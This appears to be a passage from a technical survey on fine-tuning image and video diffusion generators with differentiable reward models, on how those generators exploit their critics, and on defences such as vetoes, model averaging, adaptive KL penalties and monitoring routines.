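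Using the critic's gradient only works if the score changes smoothly with the pixels. The output of a scoring head does, and so does the probability the critic assigns to the word "yes". A written rating doesn't, because it stays at 4 until it jumps to 5.

### ReFL

Xu and colleagues introduced reward feedback learning (ReFL) together with ImageReward. They generated images in 40 steps and repeated this cycle:

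1. The generator trains on real images and captions with its original loss.
2. It starts a new image from noise and runs most of the steps without keeping the values that backpropagation needs.
3. At a random step among the last ten, it keeps those values and predicts the finished image in one jump.
4. The critic scores the predicted image, and the gradient of the score updates the generator.

The researchers chose late steps after scoring the predicted image at every step. Up to step 15, all the predictions scored badly. Between steps 15 and 30, the better images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. Using only the last step made training unstable and gave poor results, so they picked one of the late steps at random. To slow overfitting to the critic, they kept the original loss and gave the critic's loss a small weight (0.001).

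People ranked images for 466 prompts from real users and preferred ReFL's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons. RAFT, which repeatedly trains a generator on its own best-scoring images, won 49.9% of comparisons after one round and 21.0% after three.

### How far back to send the gradient

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) sent the gradient through all 50 steps of generation, a method they called DRaFT. This needs a lot of memory, which they reduced by training only LoRA matrices and recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them.

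The full version also learned poorly, because the gradient tends to grow as it passes back through each step. If every step multiplied it by 1.2, fifty steps would multiply it by about 9,100. Passing the gradient back through only the last K steps worked better, and K = 1 gave the best reward for the compute. In theory, only the full version gives an unbiased gradient (*Reward Score Matching*, 2026), but it needs too much memory for large generators.

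Clark and colleagues' success with K = 1 conflicts with what Xu and colleagues found when training through the last step. LoRA may have kept Clark and colleagues' runs stable. Training through one step can still change the whole image, because the model uses the same weights at every step.

The DRaFT-LV variant twice adds fresh noise to the finished image and removes it, then sums the gradients. It learned about twice as fast as K = 1 for around 10% more compute. On the aesthetic score that Black and colleagues used, it was more than 200 times faster than their reinforcement learning method. The images improved at first but eventually became nearly identical. Multiplying the LoRA matrices by a number below 1 moves the generator partway back to the original. Clark and colleagues found this more effective against overfitting than a KL penalty or early stopping.

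### Training the early steps too

A method that trains only the late steps has little direct influence on layout. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Direct-Align, which trains the early steps as well. The program adds noise to a finished image and stores that noise. The network then removes only a small part of the noise, and the program subtracts the rest exactly.

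Suppose a pixel has an image value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4. At t = 0.9 the mixture is −0.28. If the network estimates the noise as −0.3, removing all of it in one jump gives

(−0.28 + 0.9 × 0.3) / 0.1 = −0.1

which is far from 0.8. If the network's estimate covers only 0.05 of the 0.9, the result is

(−0.28 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.4) / 0.1 = 0.75

The critic therefore receives a clear picture even from a very noisy starting point.

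The researchers' second change was to the reward. Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO) scores one image with two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted quality added and one with an unwanted quality, and uses the difference. For a critic like PickScore, which multiplies an image vector by a text vector, this is

reward = image vector · (wanted text vector − unwanted text vector)

Anything the critic likes equally under both prompts, such as a colour tint, cancels out. CrossPairs uses the same idea when training a critic.

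Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the critic. Ten annotators and three experts then judged images for 500 prompts:

| Method | HPSv2.1 score | Rated excellent for realism | Rated excellent overall | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 480 |
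| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

Every method that raised the critic's score lowered the share of images rated excellent overall, though DRaFT-LV's drop is too small to mean much. SRPO left the critic's score unchanged, but human raters scored its images far higher. Since Direct-Align alone did worse than no training, nearly all the gain depends on the relative reward.

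The comparison favours SRPO somewhat, because its added words were about realism, which is what the judges rated. However, the SRPO generator also beat untrained FLUX when Shen and colleagues added realism words to FLUX's prompts. The method works less well for words that are rare in the critic's training data, such as "cyberpunk", which led to grid-like artefacts.

### A critic without preference training

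*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) replaces the trained critic with a frozen, ordinary VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A language model turns each video caption into yes-or-no questions about text alignment, physics and visual quality. Each question's stored answer is "yes" followed by a short explanation. The loss is the negative log probability that the VLM assigns to that answer when shown the generated video, averaged over the answer's tokens. The gradient of this loss updates the generator to make the favourable answer more likely.

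For physics and visual quality, the VLM also receives a real video with the same caption. The training set has 5,077 captioned videos and 24,252 questions, with no preference labels.

The researchers trained Wan2.1-1.3B and reported each method's best saved version on VBench-2.0, a newer version of VBench:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.99 |
| Flow-DPO | 50.27 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50.64 |
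| PickScore's gradient | 49.62 |
| VideoReward's gradient | 53.55 |
| VLM, one yes-or-no question | 53.70 |
| VLM, all questions with explanations | 55.38 |

Flow-DPO and Flow-GRPO scored below the untrained generator, which suggests unsuitable settings, so their low scores are weak evidence against the methods. The comparison between critics is more useful. The explanations matter, since the score was 53.30 with the questions alone and 52.47 with explanations shuffled between questions. The real videos matter just as much, since training without them, or with mismatched ones, gave about the same result as no training.

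Sixteen people compared the trained generator with the original on text alignment. They preferred the trained one in 29% of comparisons and the original in 17%, and called the other 54% ties. Even with questions tailored to each caption, training collapsed after about 3,000 steps. The best version also took 3.2 times as many GPU hours as the one trained on VideoReward's gradient.

### Large video generators

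Memory is the main obstacle for video, because the gradient has to pass through the critic, the decoder and at least one step of the generator. Liu and colleagues note that a VLM critic and a large video decoder do not fit together in memory on existing GPU setups without special engineering. *Diffusion-DRF* uses a lighter decoder and shows the VLM only 10 of 49 frames. *ContentV* (2025) shortens training clips from 125 frames to 29 and drops the KL penalty. Its VLM critic pushed the generator towards following prompts literally at the expense of overall quality.

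ByteDance has made the method work on large generators. Wu and colleagues used ReFL for the RewardDance runs described earlier. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), the technical report on the company's video generator, describes training against three critics at once:

- A VLM judges text alignment and whether objects keep a stable structure.
- A motion critic rewards lively movement and penalizes artefacts.
- An aesthetic critic scores key frames as still images.

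The generator predicts the clean video directly, and training maximizes the critics' combined score. The report calls this more efficient and effective than DPO, PPO (an older reinforcement learning algorithm) and GRPO, but gives no figures for the comparison where it describes the method. The team also alternated between training the generator and training the critics over several rounds, which they found more stable than updating a critic continuously. This fits the case for freezing the critic within each round.

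### Whether gradients make a critic easier to exploit

Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward can be manipulated because it is differentiable. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compares following a critic's gradient to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it.

A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 pixel values. Suppose the critic's slope is only 0.0005 for each value, and every value changes by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 256. If every change is in the direction the gradient favours, the score rises by about 1.6, which gives an 83% predicted preference for the changed image. If the directions are random, the changes nearly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.002. Random sampling would almost never find the first pattern, but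 the gradient gives the right direction for every pixel value.

The generator can make only some of these patterns, because training changes its weights and not the pixels directly. To see whether the effect still matters, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2's gradient and measured how far the HPSv2 score fell after a small, unfavourable change to each image. As this drop grew, the images' scores from PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67) tended to fall. Both trends could result from longer training, so the correlations don't prove that HPSv2's sensitivity to small changes causes the decline.

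Kim and Sim's remedy is to make the image slightly worse in the critic's view before taking the gradient:

changed image = image − ρ × gradient / length of gradient

where ρ is a small number. They make a similar change to the generator's weights. A tiny pattern that raises the score only at one exact point then gives less reward. In their tests, the method raised the scores of critics that had not supplied the reward as well.

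Shen and colleagues' table suggests that the gradient mostly speeds up exploitation of the critic. DanceGRPO uses only the critic's scores, yet its images lost about as much realism as ReFL's. In the same study, changes became visible within 30 training steps with gradients and after more than 100 with GRPO. Annotators also marked many more images as oversmoothed, oversaturated or lacking detail when the researchers used the gradient to train only on the last quarter of the noise levels than when they trained only on the first quarter.

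### Picking the best of several samples

A critic can also improve results without training. Best-of-n selection generates n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one the critic scores highest. This needs neither a gradient nor access to the generator's weights. When Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to select from sets of up to 64 images, people preferred its selections to random ones 77.1% of the time and to CLIP's selections 69.3% of the time.

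Drawing more samples brings quickly diminishing returns. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above. The gain in actual quality is smaller, because part of a top score is the critic's error. Selection can still exploit the critic's mistakes, but only those that already appear among the n samples.

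Wu and colleagues select images repeatedly during generation. Their program starts from several noise samples, keeps the most promising partial images, adds some noise back to them, and continues. With the largest critic, this search raised Seedream's score from 74.1 to 80.5, compared with 84.8 for ReFL training. With the smallest critic, search and training scored almost the same, at 75.1 and 74.9.

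### Steering a video while it forms

Flow-NRG, Liu and colleagues' guidance method, uses a critic's gradient during generation and leaves the generator's weights alone. At each step it changes the velocity:

guided velocity = velocity − w × t / (1 − t) × gradient of the score

The gradient measures how the score changes with the current noisy latent, and w sets the strength of the extra term. Since the sampler subtracts the velocity, this term moves the latent towards a higher score. The factor t / (1 − t) is 9 at t = 0.9, 1 at t = 0.5 and 0.11 at t = 0.1, so the term is strongest early in sampling. The sampler skips the term at t = 1, where the formula would divide by zero.

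An ordinary critic can't score such noisy latents. The researchers built a small critic from the generator's early layers and trained it on preference pairs, adding the same noise to both videos in each pair and assuming that the preference still held. When they guided motion alone, the guided videos beat unguided ones 74.6% of the time. With a critic trained only on clean latents, the figure was 38.6%. When they instead predicted the clean video first and scored the prediction, the resulting videos had no meaningful content.

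Users can change the weights on the three dimensions for each video. The win rates below are against unguided videos, with VideoReward as the judge:

| Weights | Text alignment | Visual quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 70.4% | 60.6% | 46.5% |
| Text 0.8, the others 0.1 each | 60.9% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| Text 0.6, the others 0.1 each | 53.3% | 68.9% | 67.6% |
| No text, the others 0.5 each | 26.65% | 86.4% | 93.2% |

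Ignoring text alignment gives videos with the best visual and motion quality, but they match their prompts less well than unguided videos in almost three out of four comparisons. The setting in the second row improves all three dimensions. Flow-DPO with a constant β did even better on all three, with the same prompts and judge.

### When to use each method

Training on the gradient makes most sense when compute is limited and the critic fits in memory beside the generator. It needs frequent human checks, because the generator learns to exploit the critic's mistakes sooner. Reinforcement learning is the better choice when the reward comes from fixed rules, written ratings or a model available only through an online service, none of which provides a usable gradient. DPO suits a critic that is too large or slow to run during training.

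Best-of-n is useful when the generator is closed, when only a few outputs are needed, or when trying out a critic before training with it. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra outputs for every request, so after about 7,700 requests it has generated as many extra outputs as 300 rounds of DanceGRPO. Guidance is worth its extra computation at each step when users want different balances of quality, motion and text alignment. If everyone wants the same balance, DPO gives better results and adds no computation when generating a video.

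## Recognising and limiting reward hacking

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a critic's score that keeps rising while other measures fall. In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.1-1.3B to raise the average HPSv3 score of each video's frames. The score rose from 4.70 to 8.10, but VBench's dynamic degree fell from 48.61 to 4.86, so the videos had almost stopped moving. HPSv3 scores still images, so it does not reward movement.

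A second critic doesn't always reveal the problem. In the same run, VideoReward's motion-quality score rose from −0.34 to 0.47 as the movement disappeared, and VisionReward's score rose too. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested VideoReward's motion score on edited videos and stiller versions of them, made by holding each frame for two or four frames or by freezing the first frame throughout. One of the stiller versions got the highest motion-quality score in 98% of cases. But in a study with 25 raters, people preferred the original to even the mildest of these changes in 96% of votes.

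Some signs of reward hacking are easy to see in a few samples. *TAGRPO* (2026) reports that training with HPSv3 alone made videos too bright and contrasty, because HPSv3 tends to score brighter images higher. Other signs appear only when researchers measure each quality separately, as with the β schedule in DPO that made videos look better but match their prompts less well.

### What different rewards do to the pictures

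In Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at UCLA compared several rewards on one generator. They trained Janus-Pro, which produces an image piece by piece, for about 3,000 steps with each of these:

- HPS, a critic trained on human preferences, led to vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, led to bare scenes with the object in the centre.
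- ORM, a VLM trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt, led to similarly bare scenes.
- HPS and the detector together gave steadier gains, but the colours stayed over-saturated.

Each reward mostly improved the measures most similar to it. Training with HPS raised aesthetic scores and lowered scores for correct objects, while training with the detector did the reverse. Under every reward, some images contained malformed structures, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

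To find out why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one malformed image for the same prompt. They counted a tie as half right:

| Reward | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
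| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did no better than guessing. The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score because they still count a racket with a bent frame as a racket. Since none of these rewards reliably detects such faults, combining them can't fix the problem.

### Adding a reward for sound structure

ArtifactReward, the researchers' addition, is an ordinary VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen instruction. They started with a plain question about whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. A program then repeatedly found images that the VLM misjudged, had a language model revise the instruction in light of those errors, and kept the versions that worked best. This needed only about 200 labelled images and no change to the VLM's weights. The score is

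score = P(no) / (P(no) + P(yes))

where P(no) is the probability that the VLM answers "no" when asked about artifacts. With probabilities of 0.6 for "no" and 0.2 for "yes", the score is 0.75. The paper doesn't say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to refine the instruction, so 80% may be too favourable.

The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each training setup. GPT-4o judged realism on a scale from 0 to 1:

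| Training reward | Janus-Pro-1B, alone | With ArtifactReward | Janus-Pro-7B, alone | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. On the 1B generator, even the original rewards raised average realism, so the damage there shows only in individual images. On the 7B generator, training with HPS or the detector alone made images less realistic than before training. The aesthetic score usually fell as realism improved. With HPS on the 7B generator, for example, it fell from 0.653 to 0.582, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour. People didn't judge these generators, so the measured size of the benefit depends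 on GPT-4o's ratings.

### The Arena recipe

Ban and colleagues combined their preference critic with rewards for specific requirements, and trained FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 with DiffusionNFT. They started with three scores for each image:

- The preference score comes from the critic trained on Arena votes, or from PickScore in a parallel set of runs.
- The faithfulness score is the share of yes-or-no questions about the requested content that the image passes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote these questions in advance, about 18 per prompt. If there is no cat, a question about the cat's colour counts as failed.
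- The constraint score comes from a similar checklist, which covers things that should be absent, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background.

A VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, answers the questions during training. Each round of 1,152 images requires about 21,000 answers for faithfulness alone, although the VLM can answer several questions at once.

The program normalises each score separately, as with VideoReward's three dimensions, here using the average and standard deviation of the current batch. Suppose preference scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and faithfulness scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10. An image that scores 4.1 for preference and 0.85 for faithfulness then gets normalised scores of 1.4 and 0.5.

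A language model labelled each prompt as strict, neutral or open. The constraint score counts only for strict prompts, where the user wants exactly what the prompt describes. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict. "Cat in red moccasins" is open, so the generator can add a garden without losing reward. Two of the researchers also labelled 400 prompts, and they agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

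### The veto

After a first round of training, the researchers examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and its images became more photographic when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. The researchers wrote a detector for each fault. The text detector checks a single image. The style detector compares the image with one from the original generator, because it is hard to tell from one picture whether training has made the style more photographic. The style detector is used only for prompts where photorealism would be a fault.

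The detectors can veto a good preference score but never add to it:

adjusted preference = preference − flag × max(preference, 0)

The flag is 1 if any relevant detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The veto caps a flagged image's normalised preference score at 0, so a score of +1.4 becomes 0 and a score of −0.6 stays the same. If the veto instead set every flagged score to 0, a fault would raise the second image's score from −0.6 to 0.

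The total reward is the equally weighted sum of the adjusted preference score, the faithfulness score and, for strict prompts, the constraint score. For an open prompt and a faithfulness score of 0.5, the veto lowers the first image's total from 1.9 to 0.5 and leaves the second image's total at −0.1.

Vetoing images with a fault worked better than giving extra reward to images without one when the Arena critic was used and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge. The generator trained with the veto beat the original in 63.5% of comparisons, while the one trained with the extra reward won 52.6%. With the extra reward, an image could make up for a weak preference score just by having no text, and the generator would have one more score to exploit.

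### Averaging two runs

Ban and colleagues trained one version of FLUX.2-dev without the detectors and another with them, and averaged the two. Both runs train LoRA matrices on top of the same frozen weights, so the average is

merged change = ½ × change from run 1 + ½ × change from run 2

If one run raises a weight by 0.02 and the other lowers it by 0.01, merging them by averaging raises it by 0.005. Merging takes no further training, and the merged generator is no slower to run if the changes are folded into its weights.

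The two runs made different mistakes. On 1,000 test prompts, the version without detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 and the version with them on 234, with only 92 prompts in common. Averaging keeps the changes the runs share and shrinks those that differ, which may include tricks learned in only one run. It also moves the generator partway back to the original when the changes conflict, much as Clark and colleagues did by scaling down their LoRA matrices. Averaging two saved versions from the same run helped less.

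### How much of the gain is real

The win rates below are for FLUX.2-dev against its original version, with the Arena critic wherever the reward includes preference:

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| With constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
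| With constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.2% |
| With the veto as well | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Training on preference alone brought no clear improvement, and on Ideogram-4 it did serious harm, with a win rate of 26.6% as judged by Gemini. The critic's score rose throughout training, while the images left out more and more of the requested content. Training on faithfulness alone also made the images worse by washing out detail. Combining the two scores works because each limits the damage the other would do alone.

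The veto didn't improve the overall win rate, but it did much better than using the same detectors as an added reward. Its main benefit seems to be that it produces a generator with different faults, which improves the averaged generator. The averaged generator's 95% confidence interval is 63.5% to 68.3%, which still overlaps the interval of 61.7% to 66.6% for the version without detectors.

Models judged all these comparisons, and Gemini also chose which of five saved versions to report for each run. The researchers trained with only one random seed, so the smaller differences could change with another seed.

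In blind votes by Arena's visitors, FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1132.8 to 1190.3 with preference, faithfulness and gated constraints, and then to 1202.1 with the veto and averaging. Most of the gain came before those last two steps, and the final 11.8 points are within the margin of error. Ideogram-4's score rose from 1204 to 1223.5 without either step.

All the researchers work for Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard. Blind voting limits their influence on the result, but they also trained the critic on earlier votes from the same website and took the training prompts from its users. So the scores show that the recipe pleases Arena's voters, but other audiences might value it less. A check on 791 prompts from outside Arena was encouraging. The final generator had a win rate of 60.1%, and the version with the added detector reward had a win rate of 46.7%.

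### KL penalties

A KL penalty keeps the generator close to the reference model, and so away from strange images that the critic scores too highly. It also limits improvements that people would like. Suppose two images get the same score, but the reference model makes one of them 100 times less often. The ideal generator under a KL penalty still makes that image 100 times less often, even if people would prefer it.

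The penalty's strength is hard to choose. *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports that Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3's average PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82 without a penalty, but only to 21.84 with one. In the original Flow-GRPO experiments, the penalty lowered the score by only 0.10 points. Ban and colleagues used a very small penalty alongside their other defences.

Keeping the generator close to the reference model can also lower image quality. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that some methods train the generator without classifier-free guidance, and that an unguided reference model can make much worse images than a guided one. A strong penalty for departing from the reference then pulls the generator towards those worse images. The paper therefore weakens the penalty for low-scoring images, which need to change, and strengthens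 it for high-scoring ones, which are more likely to result from reward hacking.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the penalty only to the images whose scores look suspicious. For each image, they compute the share of the batch it beats according to the training critic, and subtract the average share it beats according to two other critics, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the training critic but 40% and 50% on the others gets

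0.90 − (0.40 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.45

The penalty applies only to the 10% or so of images with the highest values. He et al. found this enough to prevent reward hacking while letting the generator learn freely from the rest.

The method also replaces the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the generator, since an old one becomes increasingly restrictive. This speeds up learning but removes any fixed limit on how far the generator can drift. The method also misses faults that all three critics score highly, which may well include over-saturated colour.

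Clipping, the other standard restraint in GRPO, can weaken during training. Liu and colleagues' survey describes GRPO-Guard, whose developers found that the probability ratios drift below 1 on average. Because the clipping range stays centred on 1, it no longer restrains increases and decreases evenly. GRPO-Guard corrects this by dividing each ratio by the average.

### Stopping early

Early stopping requires no extra training and works when quality rises before it falls, but it can't produce a better generator if none of the saved versions beats the original. The best of five saved versions from preference-only training of FLUX.2-dev only matched the original generator. With PickScore as the critic, Gemini preferred the original from the first check onwards.

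Collapse can also be fast. When Su and colleagues updated their video critic during training without the safeguards they later added in CoRe, dynamic degree fell from 83.72 at step 350 to 70.83 at step 400 and 16.67 at step 450. A team that checked every 200 steps could miss the whole decline.

Prompts also differ in how high their images can score. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores differed greatly between prompts. A target score that is easy to reach for one prompt may be impossible for another without exploiting the critic, so some images can get worse while the average still improves. A single stopping point is therefore a compromise between prompts whose images could improve further and prompts for which optimisation should have stopped earlier.

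### Several critics and Pareto-guided transport

Adding critics limits reward hacking only if they have different weaknesses. Their scores are usually combined in a weighted sum, but the weights take a lot of compute to tune, and a large gain on one score can offset a loss on another. Fu and colleagues added a reward for the measured amount of movement to HPSv3, which slowed the videos' loss of movement but did not stop it.

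Ba and colleagues replace the weighted sum with targets for each prompt. Before training, they generate 50 images for a prompt and score them with several critics. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high with every critic and higher with at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier, the best trade-offs the generator has found so far.

Suppose two critics give two images on the frontier the scores A = (0.8, 0.3) and B = (0.5, 0.6), and training produces two new images with scores C = (0.5, 0.1) and D = (0.2, 0.3). Optimal transport pairs new images with frontier images to minimise the total squared distance between their scores. Pairing C with A and D with B gives a total of 0.13 + 0.18 = 0.31, while the other pairing gives 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. Training therefore uses the critics' gradients to move C towards A and D towards B. The actual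 method softens the pairing slightly, so an image can have more than one target. The generator has already reached these target scores for that prompt, so training pushes it less towards extreme scores.

The method also has GPT-4o inspect the generated images at fixed intervals for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program drops the critic responsible and restores an earlier saved version of the generator, because a generator that has started to exploit a critic is hard to repair. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and the checks took 0.4% of the training budget.

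Ba and colleagues began training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four critics, two of which remained at the end. They compared each image with the original generator's image for the same prompt. With their method, 17.1% of images improved on all four critics and 2.4% got worse on all four. With the best weighted sum they tried, which used all four critics, the figures were 13.4% and 2.6%. Their method therefore mainly increased the share of images that improved on every critic, while the share that got worse on every one was nearly the same.

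The human evaluation results are stronger. Annotators preferred the new generator to the original 76.3% of the time, and to one trained with a weighted sum 79.6% of the time. They preferred it to a generator trained with only one of the two remaining critics 61.3% of the time, so choosing a good critic may account for much of the benefit. The ranking of the critics wasn't neutral, because the same group had built both remaining critics and one of the two datasets used to rank all four.

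### Updating the critic against better images

A critic that changes during training can learn to reject the generator's latest tricks. Adv-GRPO, the method in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, starts from PickScore and compares its average score for generated images with its average for high-quality reference images. If the generated images score higher, the critic is probably being exploited. The program then updates the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder with the loss

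loss = −log R(reference image) − log(1 − R(generated image))

where R is the critic's output between 0 and 1. If R is 0.4 for a reference image and 0.7 for a generated one, the loss is 0.92 + 1.20 = 2.12. Reversing the two outputs would lower it to 0.87. The update therefore raises the reference images' scores and lowers the generated ones', and the generator has to find another way to score well.

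Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO reached almost the same average PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, but twelve expert judges preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality 70.0% of the time. Two generators with nearly equal scores can therefore differ greatly in quality. Adv-GRPO didn't remove PickScore's bias entirely. In comparisons with the original Stable Diffusion 3, the judges preferred Adv-GRPO's aesthetics 72.6% of the time, but its image quality was still worse.

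The reference images determine what the updated critic learns to score highly. They came from Qwen-Image, a newer generator, so part of the benefit may come from copying a better model. Copying can't explain all of it, because more than 70% of the time the judges preferred a version of Adv-GRPO to a generator trained only to imitate the references. A team that already has the best generator would need another source of reference images, such as professional photographs.

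Updating the critic isn't safe by itself, as Su and colleagues' collapsed runs show. CoRe avoided the collapse by adding terms that keep the generator close to good real videos. A critic that learns from its own scores, as in Dual-IPO, has no such outside standard.

### Preserving movement in video

Fu and colleagues keep the critic frozen and, in some groups of outputs, replace four of the generator's own videos with good videos made elsewhere. The generator learns to imitate these while the critic scores the rest. This raised dynamic degree from 4.86 to 44.41 and lowered the HPSv3 score from 8.10 to 7.32. The method required 9,588 extra videos, some of them from stronger commercial generators. The researchers caution that a high dynamic degree doesn't show that the movement is coherent, because the measure doesn't distinguish a person walking from a shaking background.

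Li, Gao and colleagues repair the critic before freezing it. They give it the differences between successive frames as an extra input and train it on pairs in which the loser is a version of the winning video with less motion. In other pairs, the loser has random shaking added, so the critic can't succeed by rewarding all movement. An added loss term keeps its scores on ordinary videos close to the original critic's.

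On the main test set, the repaired critic never gave a stiller version the top score. When the critic's gradient was used to train a video-editing generator, movement rose by 1%, whereas it fell by 61% when the reward was a standard combination of automatic measures. This seems to be the defence that adds the least overhead when a team knows the fault in advance, since the only change to the generator's training loop is a slightly larger critic. It doesn't protect against faults that nobody thought to include.

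### A monitoring routine

No single defence is reliable, so a training run needs regular checks. The numbers below are reasonable starting points that a team should adjust to its own generator.

1. Before training, choose about 200 prompts that the generator won't train on, including strict requests and unusual styles. Save the original generator's outputs for them, with several random seeds per prompt.
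2. Damage some good outputs on purpose, for example by freezing frames, over-saturating colours or adding garbled text. If the critic prefers the damaged versions, repair it or add a detector before training starts.
3. Save the generator often, at least every 50 steps in a new setup. At each save, record the critic's score, a checklist score for requested content, movement for video, and how much the outputs for one prompt differ between seeds.
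4. Look at individual prompts as well as averages. Count how many outputs have improved on every measure and how many have become worse on every measure.
5. Have people compare new outputs with the original ones without knowing which is which, and ask about appearance, prompt match and movement separately. With 200 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a win rate below 43% is good evidence of harm. A VLM can do more frequent checks if its verdicts agree with people's on a sample.
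6. Set the stopping rules in advance. For example, pause if the critic's score rises while the checklist score falls at two saves in a row, or if movement drops by more than a fifth.
7. After a pause, return to the last good version and examine the failures. Give each recurring fault a detector with a veto, and test the detector on good images too, so that it doesn't punish what users asked for.
8. Choose the final version with one set of prompts and judges, and report its win rate on another.

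## Human labels compared with critic labels

A training run needs people to check its results even when a critic supplies the reward. How much of the labelling they should also do is a separate question, and there are four main options:

- People label pairs of outputs, and the generator trains on those pairs directly with DPO.
- People label pairs to train a critic, which then labels or rewards far more outputs.
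- A general-purpose VLM supplies the labels.
- Nobody states a preference. The signal comes from an object detector, from the probability a VLM gives to the prompt, or from the way researchers made the pair.

An ideal comparison would use one generator and one set of pairs and change only who labels them, but such experiments are hard to find. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) starts from one video generator, but its VLM labels cover 5.5 times as many videos as its human labels. Li and colleagues keep the generator, training method and critic design the same and use similar numbers of pairs, but their constructed labels and human labels are for different videos.

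### Human labels, one second at a time

Human labels have their own bias toward videos with little movement. When two videos start from independent noise, one is often clean but nearly still, while the other has the requested movement but a distorted limb. Annotators tend to choose the clean one. Wu and colleagues' generator made videos with less movement after ordinary DPO on human labels.

Their method, DenseDPO, makes both videos in a pair from the same real clip:

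starting point = (1 − η) × real video + η × noise

Each video gets its own noise but the same η, between 0.65 and 0.8, and the generator then removes the noise. The early steps of generation determine layout and movement, so the two videos share those and differ in detail. Generation also takes less compute, since a 40-step sampler runs 30 steps when η = 0.75.

Training on pairs this similar preserves movement, but with one label per pair it gave lower visual quality than ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues think DPO pushes the generator away from everything in the losing video, including the parts that look fine. To test this, they blurred the centre of 5,195 photographs and measured the prediction errors of FLUX, an image generator. The errors also rose in the parts they hadn't blurred, so training against the blurred image would make the generator worse at drawing those parts.

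DenseDPO labels each second of a video pair separately. Suppose video A is better in seconds 1, 2 and 5, video B is better in second 4, and second 3 is a tie. A single label for the whole pair would make A the winner and train the generator towards A's worse fourth second. DenseDPO applies the DPO comparison to each second with its own winner and ignores the tie. In more than 60% of the pairs, each video was better in at least one second.

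The table gives results on 419 prompts about human action. VBench measured movement and image quality, and VisionReward measured text alignment.

| Training | Pairs people labelled | Movement | Image quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.69 | 56.26 | 0.261 |
| Ordinary DPO | 30,000 | 72.55 | 61.20 | 0.355 |
| Paired videos, one label each | 30,000 | 79.95 | 59.84 | 0.347 |
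| Paired videos, a label per second | 10,000 | 84.73 | 61.52 | 0.359 |

In a separate human comparison on 128 prompts, DenseDPO beat ordinary DPO on the amount of movement and was about equal on everything else.

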